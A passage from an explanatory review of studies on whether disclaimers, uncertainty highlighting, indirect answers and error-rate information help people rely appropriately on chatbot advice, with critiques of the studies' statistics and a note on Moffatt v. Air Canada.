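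The paper's title is more definite than its result, since the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect includes both a fall in switching from about 15% to 8% and a rise to about 32%. The students also switched so rarely that there was little over-reliance for the warning to prevent, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already almost as low as it could be. The researchers deliberately wrote cases that fitted both diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

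### Disclaimers, highlighting and indirect answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The experiment used the three-step advice task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the advice.

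One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full circumstances. A third saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been unsure which word to write. The last group got indirect advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the law questions, the advice was right half the time.

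| Format of the advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Indirect | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people switch to wrong advice less often on these questions, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline. Highlighting and indirect advice also seemed to make people accept correct advice less often, but these decreases were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of switching to correct advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice.

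This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same for every answer, so it gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It might have prompted people to read the arguments more carefully. The result might also be due to chance, since the researchers tested three formats on two tasks. Their p-values also appear to be one-sided, because two equal averages have a p-value of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give 1. A two-sided test of the disclaimer's effect would give about 0.08.

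Neither the disclaimer nor the other formats significantly improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. Indirect advice in that task left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves to learn the chatbot's estimate. They followed the chatbot less but became hardly any better at choosing when to follow it. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%.

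Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the law questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. People who used chatbots more often rated the advice more favourably, but they did not rely on it differently.

The payment rules may have increased switching in every group. Participants could earn a bonus for both their first and their final answer, so someone torn between two options could choose one before the advice and the other after it. The researchers also acknowledge that participants could not ask follow-up questions or look anything up, and that a permanent disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it.

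### Doubting, checking and relying

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can often check it, but participants in most advice experiments could not. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. They reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

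General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. More specific information looked promising by comparison. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task.

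None of the 18 studies tested the effect of telling people a chatbot's overall accuracy or hallucination percentage, and such experiments appear to be very rare. The descriptions used by Cabrera and colleagues come closest, but they concern particular kinds of case. It is therefore largely unknown whether people would treat "wrong in 8% of answers" differently from "can make mistakes".

In principle, stating a chatbot's error rate as a percentage could help people decide whether to check its answers. Suppose that checking an answer takes three minutes and always reveals any error, while an unnoticed error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%. A user should check every answer from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and none from one that is wrong 1% of the time. A warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't help with this decision,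 because it is true of both.

Making answers easier to check could help even without a stated accuracy percentage. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

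Blanchard and colleagues argue that when an organisation warns people about its chatbot but also advertises it as reliable, the advertising can suppress the scepticism that the warning is meant to create. They also doubt that a warning gives the organisation much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.
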